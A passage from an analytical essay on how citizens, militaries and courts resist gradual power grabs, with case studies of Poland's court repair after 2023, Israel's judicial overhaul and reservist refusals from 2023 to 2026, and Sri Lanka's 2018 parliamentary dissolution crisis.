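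The political scientist Markowski, who leads the Polish National Election Study, thinks the defence of democracy played a large part in this. He argues that the liberal camp had for years failed to turn out its supporters while the right mobilised unusually well, and that a campaign about constitutional principles ended this pattern in 2023. Guerra and Casal Bértoa similarly argue that the government's attacks on judges, the media and civil rights brought more people to the polls.

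Voters' conduct in the referendum offers some support. Several opposition leaders had called for a boycott, and only about 40% of the electorate took part, although 74% voted for parliament. Nearly half of those who voted for parliament must therefore have declined the referendum ballot. That took considerable coordination, but many of them may simply have been following their party, so it doesn't prove that they came out to save the courts.

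The 2020 abortion ruling is the most plausible explanation for when PiS lost support, since its ratings dropped in the weeks that followed. It explains the election result less convincingly, because men and women voted in similar ways and the Third Way did well although its leaders were much more cautious about abortion than Tusk or the New Left.

Rising prices must have hurt PiS too. Inflation had passed 18% in February 2023, and Guerra and Casal Bértoa argue that the cost of living made the party's popular child benefit less appealing. But if discontent with the economy had been the main cause, one would expect Confederation to have gained a lot. It campaigned on taxes and had little interest in rescuing the courts, yet its vote barely rose, from 6.8% to 7.2%. Confederation had other weaknesses, notably its unpopularity with women, so this is weak evidence at best.

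Fatigue is harder to test. Many people were surely tired of PiS after eight years of quarrels with Brussels, Germany and various minorities, and after a scandal over the sale of visas. But voters are tired of most governments that lose after eight years, and some of what tired people of PiS was the power grab itself.

The frozen EU money probably hurt PiS mainly through this wider dissatisfaction. Guerra and Casal Bértoa put support for EU membership at about 85%, so losing tens of billions of euros in a fight with Brussels was an obvious problem for the government. It is difficult to say how many people changed their vote because of it. The freeze also kept pressure on PiS year after year, whether or not anyone was protesting. In February 2024, after Tusk won, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. It relied on the new government's plans to repair the courts,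 since Duda could veto the repairs themselves. PiS took this as confirmation that Brussels had been helping its opponents.

Several of these motives could each have been necessary to the result, because a shift of around four percentage points would have cost the new coalition its majority. The defence of democracy was very likely one of them, but the 2023 result does not show that a majority of Poles had wanted to rescue the Constitutional Tribunal for the previous eight years.

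### Governing against a president's veto

Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if everyone attends. The coalition had 248, so it could not repair the courts by ordinary legislation without the consent of a president from the side that had changed them.

The government first looked for ways around the problem. In December 2023 the culture minister used company law to dismiss the heads of public television and radio, bypassing a media council that PiS had created and filled. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the minister put the companies into liquidation, which let them keep operating under managers he chose. Public television stopped promoting PiS, but the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised PiS for years, said the method raised serious legal doubts.

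The coalition hoped to win the presidency in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, beat Warsaw's mayor, Rafał Trzaskowski, by 50.9% to 49.1%. Officials at some polling stations had mixed up the candidates' totals, and some government supporters wanted to delay the swearing-in while this was investigated. The speaker of the Sejm, a member of the coalition, refused to delay it. The government accepted a ruling that validated the result, although the ruling came from a Supreme Court chamber whose legitimacy the government denied. Polish governments could still lose elections, and this time the losing side was the one trying to undo the power grab.

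Nawrocki has used his veto far more than any predecessor. Garsztecki (2026), in *Polen ein Jahr vor den Parlamentswahlen 2027*, counts 48 vetoes by October 2026, 37 of them in Nawrocki's first year, whereas most presidents barely reached five in theirs. At the end of November Nawrocki blocked a bill to settle the status of around 3,000 judges appointed through the remodelled KRS.

These judges are the hardest part of the damage to repair. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the KRS was no longer impartial and independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2021, as Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) recounts. But the judges have been deciding divorces, debts and criminal cases for years. Voiding all their rulings would leave a great many people unsure whether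 their cases are over, while letting all of them stand would allow PiS to keep what it gained by changing the KRS. The bill tried to deal with both the judges and their rulings. Nawrocki objected that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's power to appoint them.

### The fight for the Tribunal in 2026

For over two years the government treated the Constitutional Tribunal as illegitimate. It refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, as PiS had done in 2016 when the judges were not yet on its side, and it left vacancies unfilled. It changed course in March 2026, and by September, Szczerbiak reports, the Sejm had elected eight new judges, among them Maciej Berek, a former minister close to Tusk. Nawrocki refused to swear in five of the eight, so they took their oaths in parliament.

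On 30 October one of those five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she had suspended the Tribunal's president and was taking charge as its longest-serving judge. The president, Bogdan Święczkowski, was a former senior prosecutor close to PiS. Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) describes how his supporters cut through the fence with a power tool that evening and police stopped him from entering the court. Nawrocki turned his plane around on the way to Senegal and entered the building, where he and Korwin-Piotrowska clashed. Such open confrontation is unusual in a gradual power grab, which normally proceeds through quiet procedural steps. Nawrocki called the takeover a coup d'état. Meduza's *Poland’s constitutional court chief suspended amid escalating judicial standoff* (2026) quotes Tusk's reply that restoring the rule of law "requires decisive action."

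The government has the better argument about who may choose the judges. The European Commission agrees that parliament has that right, according to Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026). The Tribunal held in December 2015, before PiS controlled it, that a president must promptly swear in judges whom the Sejm has properly elected. Nawrocki's side replies that the oath has real constitutional status, and that judges who took it elsewhere have in effect given up their seats.

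The government's case is weaker on procedure. A general assembly of the Tribunal needs two-thirds of its judges, normally ten out of 15, but only the eight new ones attended the meeting on 3 November, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Their supporters say eight was enough because only 12 judges were eligible, a count that leaves out the last of the understudies and the two leaders whom Korwin-Piotrowska had just suspended. PiS is in a weak position to object, because only six judges took part in the December 2016 vote that made Przyłębska the candidate for Tribunal president, as Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) reports.

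That precedent is a reason to distrust PiS's indignation, but eight judges who all owe their seats to the governing majority are still unlikely to be a strong check on it. The government's defenders speak of "transitional justice", meaning exceptional measures to repair a court that had already stopped being a check. Szczerbiak warns of a lasting legal dualism in which people obey whichever judges their own side appointed. For over two years Poland tried the slow repair that Bianchi and colleagues described, and it is now trying something closer to their other option, a quick purge.

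Rzeczpospolita reports in *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) that on 4 December the eight judges adopted rules for assigning the Tribunal's backlog in alphabetical order so that they could begin hearing cases. They can start issuing rulings, but Nawrocki and PiS do not recognise them as the Tribunal.

### The next election

The coalition faces voters again in autumn 2027, before Poland's recovery could count as sustained under the five-year standard. Its prospects are poor. Garsztecki notes that the coalition has made slow progress on liberalising abortion, which mattered to many of its younger supporters, and on holding PiS politicians to account. Inflation has reached 4.1% this year. A November poll reported in Teraz.sk's *Občianska koalícia by vyhrala voľby, poľská vláda by stratila väčšinu* (2026) put the Civic Coalition first but showed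 the government losing its majority, much as happened to PiS in 2023.

Splitting votes between separate lists may now hurt the parties that once benefited from it. *Tak mógłby wyglądać nowy Sejm. Te sondaże pokazują zupełnie inny układ* (2026), in Rzeczpospolita, reports another poll from that month in which the right won a majority if the governing parties ran separately. If they ran together against a divided right, they took 41.6% of the vote and 241 seats, ten more than they would need for a majority. The right has also begun to split. The former PiS prime minister Mateusz Morawiecki now leads his own group, which stood just above 5% in the Teraz.sk poll. If it falls below the threshold, its votes could be wasted, as the left's were in 2015.

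## People the state needs who refuse to serve: Israel, 2023 to 2026

Poland's opposition needed eight years and an election to stop PiS. In Israel, opponents of Benjamin Netanyahu's plan for the courts made him pause it within twelve weeks, when the next election was more than three years away. They had help from people the government could not easily do without, including fighter pilots and airport workers.

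### Protest and refusal

Refusal means withholding work, obedience or votes from a ruler who needs them. It takes away something the government uses, while protest signals opposition, which may worry a government but leaves its powers intact. If 100 air traffic controllers stay at home, planes don't take off, but the state works as usual on Sunday morning after 100,000 people march on Saturday evening.

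The earlier example, in which 40 people out of 100 had to act at once, assumed that each person's resistance counted equally. If five of the 100 fly the air force's planes, those five may be enough, at least until planes can fly without pilots. They will also find it easier to coordinate, because members of a squadron can ask one another what they would do. The claim that stopping a power grab takes many people is therefore weaker where a state depends on small groups of specialists.

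People who refuse to work or serve usually risk more than people who march. Strikers lose pay, soldiers can go to prison, and the service they withhold may protect their own families. Any group with enough leverage can also use refusal, whether or not the majority supports it. In 2005 some Israeli soldiers refused orders to help remove Jewish settlers from Gaza, and much of the Israeli left condemned them.

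### The plan of January 2023

Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced the plan on 4 January 2023, six days after the government took office with 64 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. It had four main parts:

- Judicial appointments: A committee of three Supreme Court judges, two members of the Bar Association, two ministers and two members of parliament chose Israel's judges. Supreme Court appointments needed seven of the nine votes, so the three judges could block any candidate by voting together. The plan would have given the governing coalition a majority on the committee.
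- Override: The Supreme Court would have needed a very large majority of its judges to strike down a law, and parliament could have passed the law again with 61 votes.
- Reasonableness: Courts could cancel a government decision that they found extremely unreasonable, even if it broke no specific law. The plan would have ended or severely limited this power.
- Legal advisers: The attorney general and the ministries' lawyers gave opinions that bound ministers. The plan would have let ministers ignore them.

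Supporters thought the plan corrected a court that had taken too much power for itself. Israel has no formal constitution, only a set of Basic Laws, and parliament passed the most important one on civil rights in 1992 by 32 votes to 21, with more than half of its members absent. Three years later the court held that it could strike down ordinary laws that conflicted with the Basic Laws. Its judges could also veto new appointments to the court. Two weeks after Levin's announcement, the court used the vague standard of "unreasonable" to make Netanyahu dismiss Aryeh Deri, a senior minister and the leader of a party that almost 400,000 people had voted for. Deri had recently been convicted of tax offences and had led a court to believe he would leave politics.

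Critics replied that the court was the only real check on a parliamentary majority. Israel has a single-chamber parliament, a mostly ceremonial president and no states or provinces, and a simple majority can amend most of the Basic Laws. Supporters could cite other democracies for nearly every part of the plan. American politicians choose judges, for example, and Canadian legislatures can override some court rulings. But both countries are federations with two national chambers, and a Canadian override expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Critics also noted that Netanyahu, who was on trial for corruption and denies the charges, would have gained influence over which judges might hear his appeal.

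Supporters had a reasonable case for changing how Israel chose its judges, and some critics of the plan agreed with parts of it. The danger came mostly from combining the changes, because a coalition that could pick the judges, overrule them and ignore its own lawyers would have had very little left to stop it.

### Twelve weeks

Opponents protested every Saturday for 39 weeks, starting on 7 January. Israeli media, citing the police, put the Tel Aviv crowd on the second Saturday at about 80,000. Organisers claimed 500,000 people across the country on 11 March, or about one Israeli in 20. Organisers tend to overstate such figures, but even half that number would be a very large turnout for so small a country.

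The government responded on 20 March by softening the appointments bill so that the coalition would choose only the first two Supreme Court judges in each parliamentary term by itself. It still intended to pass the bill within days.

By then reservists had begun to threaten to refuse service. Israel's air force depends heavily on reserve pilots, who train almost every week and often volunteer for more service than the law requires. They could therefore weaken the air force without disobeying an order, by ceasing to volunteer, unlike the Brazilian commanders who had refused a few months earlier to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power. In early March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in a squadron of long-range strike aircraft said they would skip a training day to join the protests. They reported to base after talks with their commanders, but over the next two weeks hundreds of reservists in the air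 force, special forces and intelligence said they would stop volunteering.

On 25 March Defence Minister Yoav Gallant, a member of Netanyahu's Likud party, called for a halt to the legislation. He said the dispute had spread into the army and was an immediate threat to the country's security. A few other Likud members had similar doubts. If four of the coalition's 64 members had voted with the opposition, the bill would have failed on a 60–60 tie.

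Netanyahu announced Gallant's dismissal the next evening. Huge crowds came out within hours and blocked Tel Aviv's main highway late into the night. In the morning the Histadrut, Israel's main trade union federation, called a general strike, with the support of many large employers. Flights stopped leaving the main airport. Shopping centres, universities and Israeli embassies closed, and hospitals cut back to urgent care. That evening, 27 March, Netanyahu paused the legislation until parliament's next session. Two weeks later he announced that Gallant would stay.

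Netanyahu said he had acted to prevent a civil war. The order of events suggests that refusal mattered a great deal. Eleven weeks of marches had produced only a softer bill, and the pause came about 48 hours after Gallant's speech. But the marches and the refusals are hard to separate. Many of the reservists had been marching since January, and the Histadrut stayed out of the dispute until the public reacted to Gallant's dismissal. Economic pressure probably contributed too. The shekel had weakened and some technology companies had moved money abroad, but this had been going on for weeks, so it doesn't explain why Netanyahu gave way that Monday.

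Most likely, the protests made refusal respectable, the reservists' threats split Likud, and the strike made further delay very expensive. If so, neither a few thousand reservists nor half a million marchers could have succeeded alone.

### The July law

Talks between the government and opposition at the president's residence broke down in June. Netanyahu then said he had dropped the override, and the coalition proposed a much narrower bill. It would stop courts from using the reasonableness standard against decisions by the government, the prime minister or other ministers.

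More reservists threatened to refuse service this time. On 21 July, 1,142 air force reservists, more than 400 of them pilots, signed a letter saying they would stop volunteering if the bill passed. The next day Brothers in Arms, the main protest group for reservists, said 10,000 more from other parts of the military would do the same, by its own count. Parliament passed the law anyway on 24 July, by 64 votes to 0, after the opposition walked out.

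Unlike in March, the Histadrut did not strike and no coalition member broke ranks. The Histadrut's leader tried to broker a compromise instead, and although about 150 large companies closed for the day, the airport and most public services kept working. Gallant was filmed in the chamber pleading with Levin for a compromise, but he then voted for the law. The law was also a smaller change, so it was easier to defend as a modest reform. The reservists' threat therefore failed as a deterrent, even though many more people had made it than in March.

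PiS had also come back with smaller changes in 2017, but only after people in Poland had stopped protesting. Israel's protesters were still organised, and they were resisting a narrow legal change that might have drawn little attention by itself.

The Supreme Court struck the law down instead. All 15 judges heard the case in September, and they ruled eight to seven on 1 January 2024. Twelve of them also held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, though it had never struck one down before. The plan's supporters saw judges deciding the limits of their own power as the original problem. The outcome also depended on timing, because two of the eight judges in the majority had retired in October and had only three months to finish their pending cases. If the ruling had come after mid-January, the remaining judges would have upheld the law by seven votes to six.

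### What the war changed

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack from Gaza in which the attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Organisers cancelled that evening's protest, and Brothers in Arms told its members to report for duty. The army called up around 300,000 reservists, and the pilots who had stopped volunteering flew again.

The government needed its reservists more than ever, which in principle gave them their greatest leverage. But they could hardly use it, because refusing to fly would have endangered their own families and the soldiers on the ground. Military refusal therefore works best as a threat in peacetime, when both sides still have time to avoid the harm.

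Some of Netanyahu's supporters blame the refusers for the attack. Intelligence officers had warned Netanyahu during 2023 that Israel's enemies saw its internal crisis as a weakness. But both the plan and the resistance to it were part of that crisis, and Hamas had been preparing a large attack since before Levin announced the plan. The refusals may have affected when Hamas attacked, which would be a serious harm, but they cannot have been the original reason for the attack.

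Protests resumed during the war, mostly over the hostages. In September 2024, after Hamas killed six of them, the Histadrut called another general strike to demand a deal for the rest. Many towns and workplaces did not take part, and a labour court ruled the strike political and ordered it to end the same afternoon. The government did not change its policy.

The government had paused contentious legislation because the opposition politician Benny Gantz made this a condition of joining an emergency government. Gantz left in June 2024. Levin refused for more than a year to let the appointments committee vote on a new Supreme Court president, until the court ordered him to. In January 2025 he and Gideon Sa'ar, a former critic of the 2023 plan who had joined the government, presented a new version of the appointments bill. Parliament passed it on 27 March 2025, two years to the day after the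 general strike. The vote was 67 to 1, with most of the opposition boycotting.

The law replaced the Bar Association's two representatives with two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. Supreme Court appointments would need five of nine votes, including at least one from each political camp, but would not require any judge's vote. Critics argued that this would turn judges into representatives of political camps and give too little weight to professional ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*.

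This law was much milder than the one Netanyahu had paused. It gave the opposition a veto over Supreme Court appointments and would take effect only after the next election, so the war alone cannot explain why it passed. But opponents also had many other demands on their attention that month. Israel had resumed the war in Gaza nine days before the law passed, the government had just voted to dismiss the head of the domestic security service, and 59 hostages were still in Gaza. Tens of thousands of people protested over some combination of these issues, but there was no general strike.

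The army had become less tolerant of dissent as well. Two weeks after the vote, almost 1,000 current and former air force reservists signed a letter calling for the hostages' return even if it meant ending the war. They did not threaten to refuse service, but the air force decided to dismiss those still serving. In 2023, its commanders had mostly tried to change reservists' minds.

### The 2026 election and the repeal bills

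Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority on 27 October 2026. The final count in Globes' *Count complete* (2026) gave it 53 seats, including 27 for Likud. The comparison with the 2022 election is striking:

| Parties | Seats in 2022 | Seats in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netanyahu's bloc | 64 | 53 | −11 |
| Other mainly Jewish parties | 46 | 48 | +2 |
| Mainly Arab parties | 10 | 19 | +9 |

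The mainly Jewish opposition, which had supplied most of the protesters, barely grew. Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid report in *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews* (2026) that a clear majority of Israeli Jews supported Netanyahu's bloc. The Arab parties made nearly all the opposition's gains, although Arab citizens had mostly stayed away from the 2023 protests.

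Some of that gain reversed an accident of the 2022 election, when an Arab party and a left-wing party each fell just short of the 3.25% threshold for entering parliament. This wasted about 6% of the vote and helped give Netanyahu a majority. As in Poland in 2015, the power grab began partly because some of its opponents narrowly missed a threshold.

The result is also weak evidence of what voters thought about the courts. It was the first general election since the Hamas attack, and voters were also weighing the war, the hostages and the failure to prevent the attack. The war seems to have made the government's later steps harder to resist, but it probably also contributed to the government losing its majority.

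That majority has not been enough to replace Netanyahu. Xinhua's *Can Eisenkot form Israeli gov't after getting mandate?* (2026) reports that 67 members recommended that Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who leads the centrist Yashar party, form a government. President Isaac Herzog gave Eisenkot 28 days from 8 November, with a possible 14-day extension. But Eisenkot's own alliance has only 48 seats, and many of its politicians refuse to govern with the Arab parties. Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister while coalition talks continued.

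The same 67 members can still pass laws together. On 17 November they replaced the speaker of the Knesset with one of Eisenkot's allies, and the next day they began to repeal Netanyahu's legislation. The bill to repeal the judicial appointments law easily passed its preliminary vote, though reports differ on the count. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws* gives it as 67 to 47, while Swan (2026), in *Eisenkot bloc advances bills to reverse judicial and media reforms*, and Israel National News' *Judicial reform laws headed for repeal* (2026) give it as 63 to 47.

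Reports of the first reading on 30 November differ more. The Jerusalem Post reports a vote of 60 to 4, but Israel National News' *Knesset passes bill reversing changes to Judicial Selection Committee in first reading* (2026) gives 60 to 43. The vote was almost certainly 60 to 43, since Netanyahu's bloc has 53 members and opposed the bill, and the Jerusalem Post appears to have dropped the 3.

On 7 December a special committee approved the bill for its second and third (final) readings, and the full parliament was due to vote later that day. NEWSru.co.il's *Законопроект об отмене изменений комиссии по выбору судей утвержден к окончательному принятию* (2026) also describes the rest of the programme. The committee handling the appointments bill is also working on the attorney general's powers. A second committee is working on changes to the unit that investigates police officers, and a third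 on a March 2023 law that made it harder to declare a prime minister unfit for office.

Levin, still justice minister in the caretaker government, calls the repeal corrupt because it would bring back the Bar Association's representatives. Lawyers would again help choose judges they might appear before, which is a real conflict of interest. Gilad Kariv, who chairs the first committee, wants to restore the old system before anyone debates how to improve it.

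Israel can undo these laws faster than Poland can because its president has no veto. The new appointments rules applied only from this parliament onwards, so a prompt repeal would leave few or no judges whose status anyone could dispute. But the same lack of checks made the laws easy to pass, and a future coalition with 61 seats could bring them back. The present majority is also fragile. It needs the Arab parties to outvote Netanyahu's bloc, and Swan notes that Likud has advanced a bill to suspend the parliamentary rights of members who refuse to recognise Hamas as a terrorist organisation. That bill passed its preliminary reading only because Eisenkot's bloc and the Arab parties boycotted the vote, so it is unlikely to go further in this parliament.

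### One package or a series of steps

Israel is a doubtful example of a gradual power grab because Levin announced the main steps together. Each was lawful in form, and the coalition could have introduced them a year apart. By presenting them at one press conference, Levin let opponents see the steps' combined effect in advance, which Przeworski thinks they need to do and usually can't.

The announcement also meets the standard for a trigger, because it was far larger than anything earlier governments had attempted and observers could see that it was alarming before the first protest. Gallant's dismissal was a second trigger, although it was not a step in the plan. The resistance of early 2023 is therefore consistent with the claim that people need a trigger to resist, but it doesn't show that they would have resisted the same changes introduced slowly.

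What happened afterwards is more informative, because the government did then proceed in pieces:

| Part of the plan | In 2023 | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judicial appointments | Paused in March | Milder law passed in March 2025; repeal bill ready for its final votes in December 2026 |
| Override | Dropped in June | Not revived |
| Reasonableness | Passed in July | Struck down by the Supreme Court in January 2024 |
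| Legal advisers | Not passed | Later law let ministers disregard the attorney general; repeal bill passed its first reading around 1 December 2026 |

The government failed to pass the package, but it got three of the four parts through parliament separately, at least in reduced form. That is fairly good evidence that smaller steps are harder to stop. The comparison is imperfect because the war intervened, the appointments law was much weaker by 2025, and the government had learned from its first defeat. The best test is the July law, which passed before the war, while the protest movement was still strong.

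But the July protests also count against one part of the argument. In the example of the hundred people, a gradual grab succeeds because those alarmed by one step have dropped out by the next, but in Israel they kept protesting. The January announcement had led to an organised movement with a regular meeting time and a list of what the government wanted. Six months later, that movement brought out huge crowds against a bill about a single legal doctrine. An early trigger can apparently keep people resisting later steps that would not have alarmed them on their own.

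## A clear rule and a court willing to apply it: Sri Lanka, 2018

Israel's Supreme Court struck down the reasonableness law by a single vote, though no written text clearly settled the question. Sri Lanka's Supreme Court had an easier question in 2018. President Maithripala Sirisena had dissolved parliament a little over three years after it first met, and the constitution barred him from doing so before four and a half years. All seven judges who heard the case ruled against him, and three days later he reinstated the prime minister he had dismissed.

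### Rule, court and compliance

A court can stop a power grab only if a written rule is precise enough that a breach is hard to deny, judges are willing to say that the leader broke it, and officials obey the judges. If the rule says only that governments must act reasonably, honest judges can disagree about whether the leader broke it. A precise rule is little use if the leader has chosen the judges, as PiS eventually did in Poland. A government can also ignore judges who rule against it, as PiS did in 2016 when it refused to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings. Colombia's president, by contrast, accepted a 2010 ruling that blocked a referendum on letting him seek a third term.

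Precise rules also help people outside the courtroom. In Weingast's model, citizens fail to defend their rights partly because they disagree about what counts as a violation. If the constitution gives a date, all 100 people in the earlier example can check a calendar, and each knows the others can too.

The drawback is that a precise rule also tells a patient leader exactly how to stay within the law.

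### The Nineteenth Amendment

Sri Lanka's 1978 constitution created a very powerful presidency. Mahinda Rajapaksa, president from 2005 to 2015, strengthened it in 2010 with an amendment that abolished the two-term limit and weakened outside control over appointments. Sirisena, his health minister, left in late 2014 to run against him, promising to reduce the powers of the office. Sirisena won in January 2015 with the support of Ranil Wickremesinghe's United National Party (UNP) and made Wickremesinghe prime minister.

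The Nineteenth Amendment, which took effect that May, kept part of the promise. Besides restoring the term limit, it made four changes that mattered in 2018:

- Dissolution: The president could not dissolve parliament until four and a half years after its first meeting, unless two-thirds of all its members asked for it.
- Dismissal: The president lost the power to remove the prime minister at will.
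- Lawsuits: People could ask the Supreme Court to review a president's official acts for breaches of their fundamental rights. Presidents had previously been immune while in office.
- Appointments: A Constitutional Council gained a decisive say over who became a senior judge or sat on the commissions overseeing elections and the police.

Sirisena had worked hard to find the votes for these limits, according to Perera (2021), in *The unresolved constitutional dilemma*.

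### Seven weeks

The partnership had largely failed by late 2017, and in February 2018 Rajapaksa's new party easily won the local elections. Sirisena blamed Wickremesinghe for a central bank bond scandal and for not properly investigating an alleged plot to kill him. Perera thinks Sirisena was also trying to survive politically by joining forces with the more popular Rajapaksa.

| Date | Sirisena and Rajapaksa | Their opponents and the courts |
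| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | Sirisena swears in Rajapaksa as prime minister and dismisses Wickremesinghe | Wickremesinghe refuses to leave the official residence |
| 27 October | Sirisena prorogues parliament, meaning that he suspends its sittings | The speaker presses for a vote; protests begin |
| 9 November | Sirisena dissolves parliament and calls an election for 5 January | Petitioners go to the Supreme Court, which suspends the dissolution on 13 November |
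| 14–16 November | Rajapaksa's supporters disrupt parliament; Sirisena rejects its votes | Parliament passes two motions of no confidence in Rajapaksa |
| 3 December | Rajapaksa appeals | The Court of Appeal bars him and his ministers from acting in office |
| 12–14 December | Sirisena still resists reappointing Wickremesinghe | Parliament backs Wickremesinghe; the Supreme Court annuls the dissolution and leaves the Court of Appeal's order in force |
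| 15–16 December | Rajapaksa resigns and Sirisena reinstates Wickremesinghe | |

### The president's legal argument

Nobody disputed that parliament had first met on 1 September 2015, so the four-and-a-half-year rule in Article 70 barred the president from dissolving it on his own initiative before March 2020. Its members had not asked him to dissolve it. The attorney general argued that Article 33(2)(c) gave the president a separate power with no time limit. That article, which the Nineteenth Amendment had itself added, let him "summon, prorogue and dissolve Parliament" and listed this among powers held "in addition to" those elsewhere in the constitution. On this reading, the Article 70 rule applied only when parliament asked for its own dissolution.

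Sirisena's side also argued, on practical grounds, that a deadlocked parliament could paralyse the country for years. Only two of the seven parliamentary elections between 1989 and 2015 had given one party or alliance a clear majority, and the 2015 amendment had removed the president's power to dissolve a parliament that kept rejecting the budget. They saw nothing undemocratic in letting the people vote.

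The Supreme Court of Sri Lanka (2018) answered that Article 33(2)(c) names the president's power to dissolve parliament, but only Article 70 explains how to use it. Article 70 requires the president to issue a proclamation and limits when he may do so, so every dissolution by a president has to satisfy it. If Article 33 created an unlimited power, the time limit would be pointless, and a president could dissolve parliament to escape impeachment or because he disliked the result of an election. If the country needed an early election, two-thirds of the members could ask for one.

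The attorney general also argued that impeachment was the proper remedy for a president who broke the constitution. The judges called this a non sequitur, because a dissolved parliament can't impeach the president.

The court read the text correctly, but the rule left room for dispute even though it included a date. The lawyers argued for four days because the 2015 amendment included the power to dissolve parliament in two places without making one provision subject to the other.

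The rule on dismissing a prime minister was much less clear. The amendment had deleted the president's express power to dismiss one, but it still let him appoint whoever he thought most likely to have parliament's confidence. Rajapaksa's allies argued that the power to appoint included the power to dismiss. They also claimed the cabinet had ceased to exist when Sirisena's alliance left the coalition, because only a "national government" could have more than 30 ministers. The Sinhala text of another article of the constitution also mentioned the "removal" of a prime minister. In *Removal of Prime Minister and dissolution of Parliament* (2018), Gunatilleke, Samararatne and colleagues rejected the case for the dismissal, though they wrote it at the request of a politician who argued against the dissolution in court.

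The Supreme Court left that question undecided. Opponents forced Rajapaksa out without needing a ruling on the dismissal, because a government falls if parliament passes a motion of no confidence in it. After the two votes in November, 122 members asked the Court of Appeal to make Rajapaksa show what authority he had to remain in office.

### The judges

Sirisena had appointed Chief Justice Nalin Perera two weeks before the crisis, but the Constitutional Council had approved the choice. *The Courts Respond to Executive Tyranny in Sri Lanka* (Gomez, 2019) attributes much of the judges' independence to the 2015 amendment. Under Rajapaksa, parliament had removed a chief justice in an impeachment that Gomez calls illegal.

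Three judges issued the interim order in November. Some of the president's supporters then asked for a larger bench, as News 1st's *Dissolution of Parliament quashed by Supreme Court* (2018) reports, and seven judges heard the full case. All seven ruled against the president, so the larger bench made the decision harder to blame on a few hostile judges.

### Who obeyed, and why

Rajapaksa needed the support of 113 of the 225 members of parliament. The prorogation of parliament gave him more than two weeks to win members over, and one member claimed to have recorded an offer of $2.8 million, according to The Conversation. Some members switched sides, but the main Tamil and Muslim parties refused to support him. Perera attributes their refusal partly to the doubtful legal basis for his appointment and partly to his Sinhala nationalism.

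When parliament met again, Rajapaksa's supporters threw chairs and chilli powder, and police officers were among the injured. The speaker, Karu Jayasuriya, held the votes anyway. Each time, Sirisena rejected the result and asked for a different procedure. He had said he would not reappoint Wickremesinghe even if all 225 members supported him.

People demonstrated in Colombo almost every day. Global Voices quotes one protester who had come for democracy and good governance, not for Wickremesinghe. A senior Buddhist monk refused to receive President Sirisena. The protests probably encouraged wavering politicians, but Sirisena held out against them for seven weeks, and his supporters held large rallies too.

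Civil servants and other officials were divided. State media came under Rajapaksa's control almost immediately, and by mid-November key state institutions were on his side, according to The Conversation. But the Police Commission reversed the transfer of a detective investigating the murder of a newspaper editor, and Ratnajeevan Hoole, one of the Election Commission's three members, personally petitioned the Supreme Court against the dissolution.

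The Election Commission mattered most because the interim orders named it directly, forbidding its members to prepare for the January election. The preparations stopped, and even if Sirisena disagreed with the judges, he could not hold an election without the commission. This kind of compliance resembles the refusal of Israel's reservists, except that a court order makes it a legal duty, so officials don't have to decide for themselves whether to defy the president.

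The army did not enforce either side's claim. Military representatives attended Rajapaksa's swearing-in, but no soldiers came to remove Wickremesinghe from his residence.

China quickly recognised Rajapaksa as prime minister. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sri Lanka's president reinstates prime minister he fired 2 months ago* that the United States and India quietly pressed Sirisena to back down. The American and Japanese governments froze more than a billion dollars in aid.

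Sirisena also had a financial reason to comply. Sri Lanka had no budget for 2019 and had to repay about $1 billion of foreign debt in January. Attanayake and Kapur (2018) point out in *The End of Sri Lanka's Political Crisis* that a president could spend public money without parliament's approval only if parliament had been dissolved, and then only for about three months. Once the judges annulled the dissolution, Sirisena was about two weeks from having no lawful way to pay for the government.

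He said he gave way out of respect for parliamentary tradition, which is hard to believe because he had just ignored two votes of no confidence. The court orders clearly changed what he did, but it also helped that parliament controlled public money and that the election commission obeyed the judges. *Resilience through Synergy* (2021) similarly attributes the outcome to judges and lawyers acting together with the speaker and civil society.

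### A sudden act

Sri Lanka is a poor counterexample to the claim that gradual power grabs go unresisted, because Sirisena's was sudden. He dismissed the prime minister without warning on a Friday night and dissolved parliament two weeks later. The legal scholar Asanga Welikala called the dismissal a "constitutional coup", and others adopted the term, although a writer in the Colombo Telegraph objects that nothing about it was constitutional. "Self-coup" fits better, since Sirisena was trying to rule without the legislature.

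The dismissal also passes the test for a trigger. On the night of the dismissal, The Wire published a legal analysis that called it illegal, before anyone knew how parliament or the public would respond. The dissolution was an even clearer trigger because the constitution expressly forbade it.

Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2010 and his brother Gotabaya in 2020 both expanded the president's powers by constitutional amendment, with the necessary two-thirds of parliament. Sirisena tried to gain power by proclamation instead, and failed. This fits the view that power grabs provoke resistance when they are illegal but not when they are lawful.

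But the Rajapaksas had far more support in 2020. Their amendment that year received 156 votes, enough to change the constitution lawfully, while in 2018 Sirisena and Mahinda Rajapaksa could not get 113. If leaders make sudden, illegal moves mainly when they are too weak to use lawful ones, such moves will often fail even if their suddenness makes no difference. The same problem affects any comparison between the success rates of coups and gradual power grabs.

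### What the ruling saved

The reinstated government worked badly. On Easter Sunday 2019, suicide bombers killed more than 250 people, although the intelligence service had received a warning over two weeks earlier. A parliamentary committee found that after the crisis Sirisena had stopped inviting the prime minister to National Security Council meetings. The attacks destroyed what confidence people still had in the government. That November Gotabaya Rajapaksa won the presidency with 52% of the vote and made Mahinda prime minister, this time lawfully.

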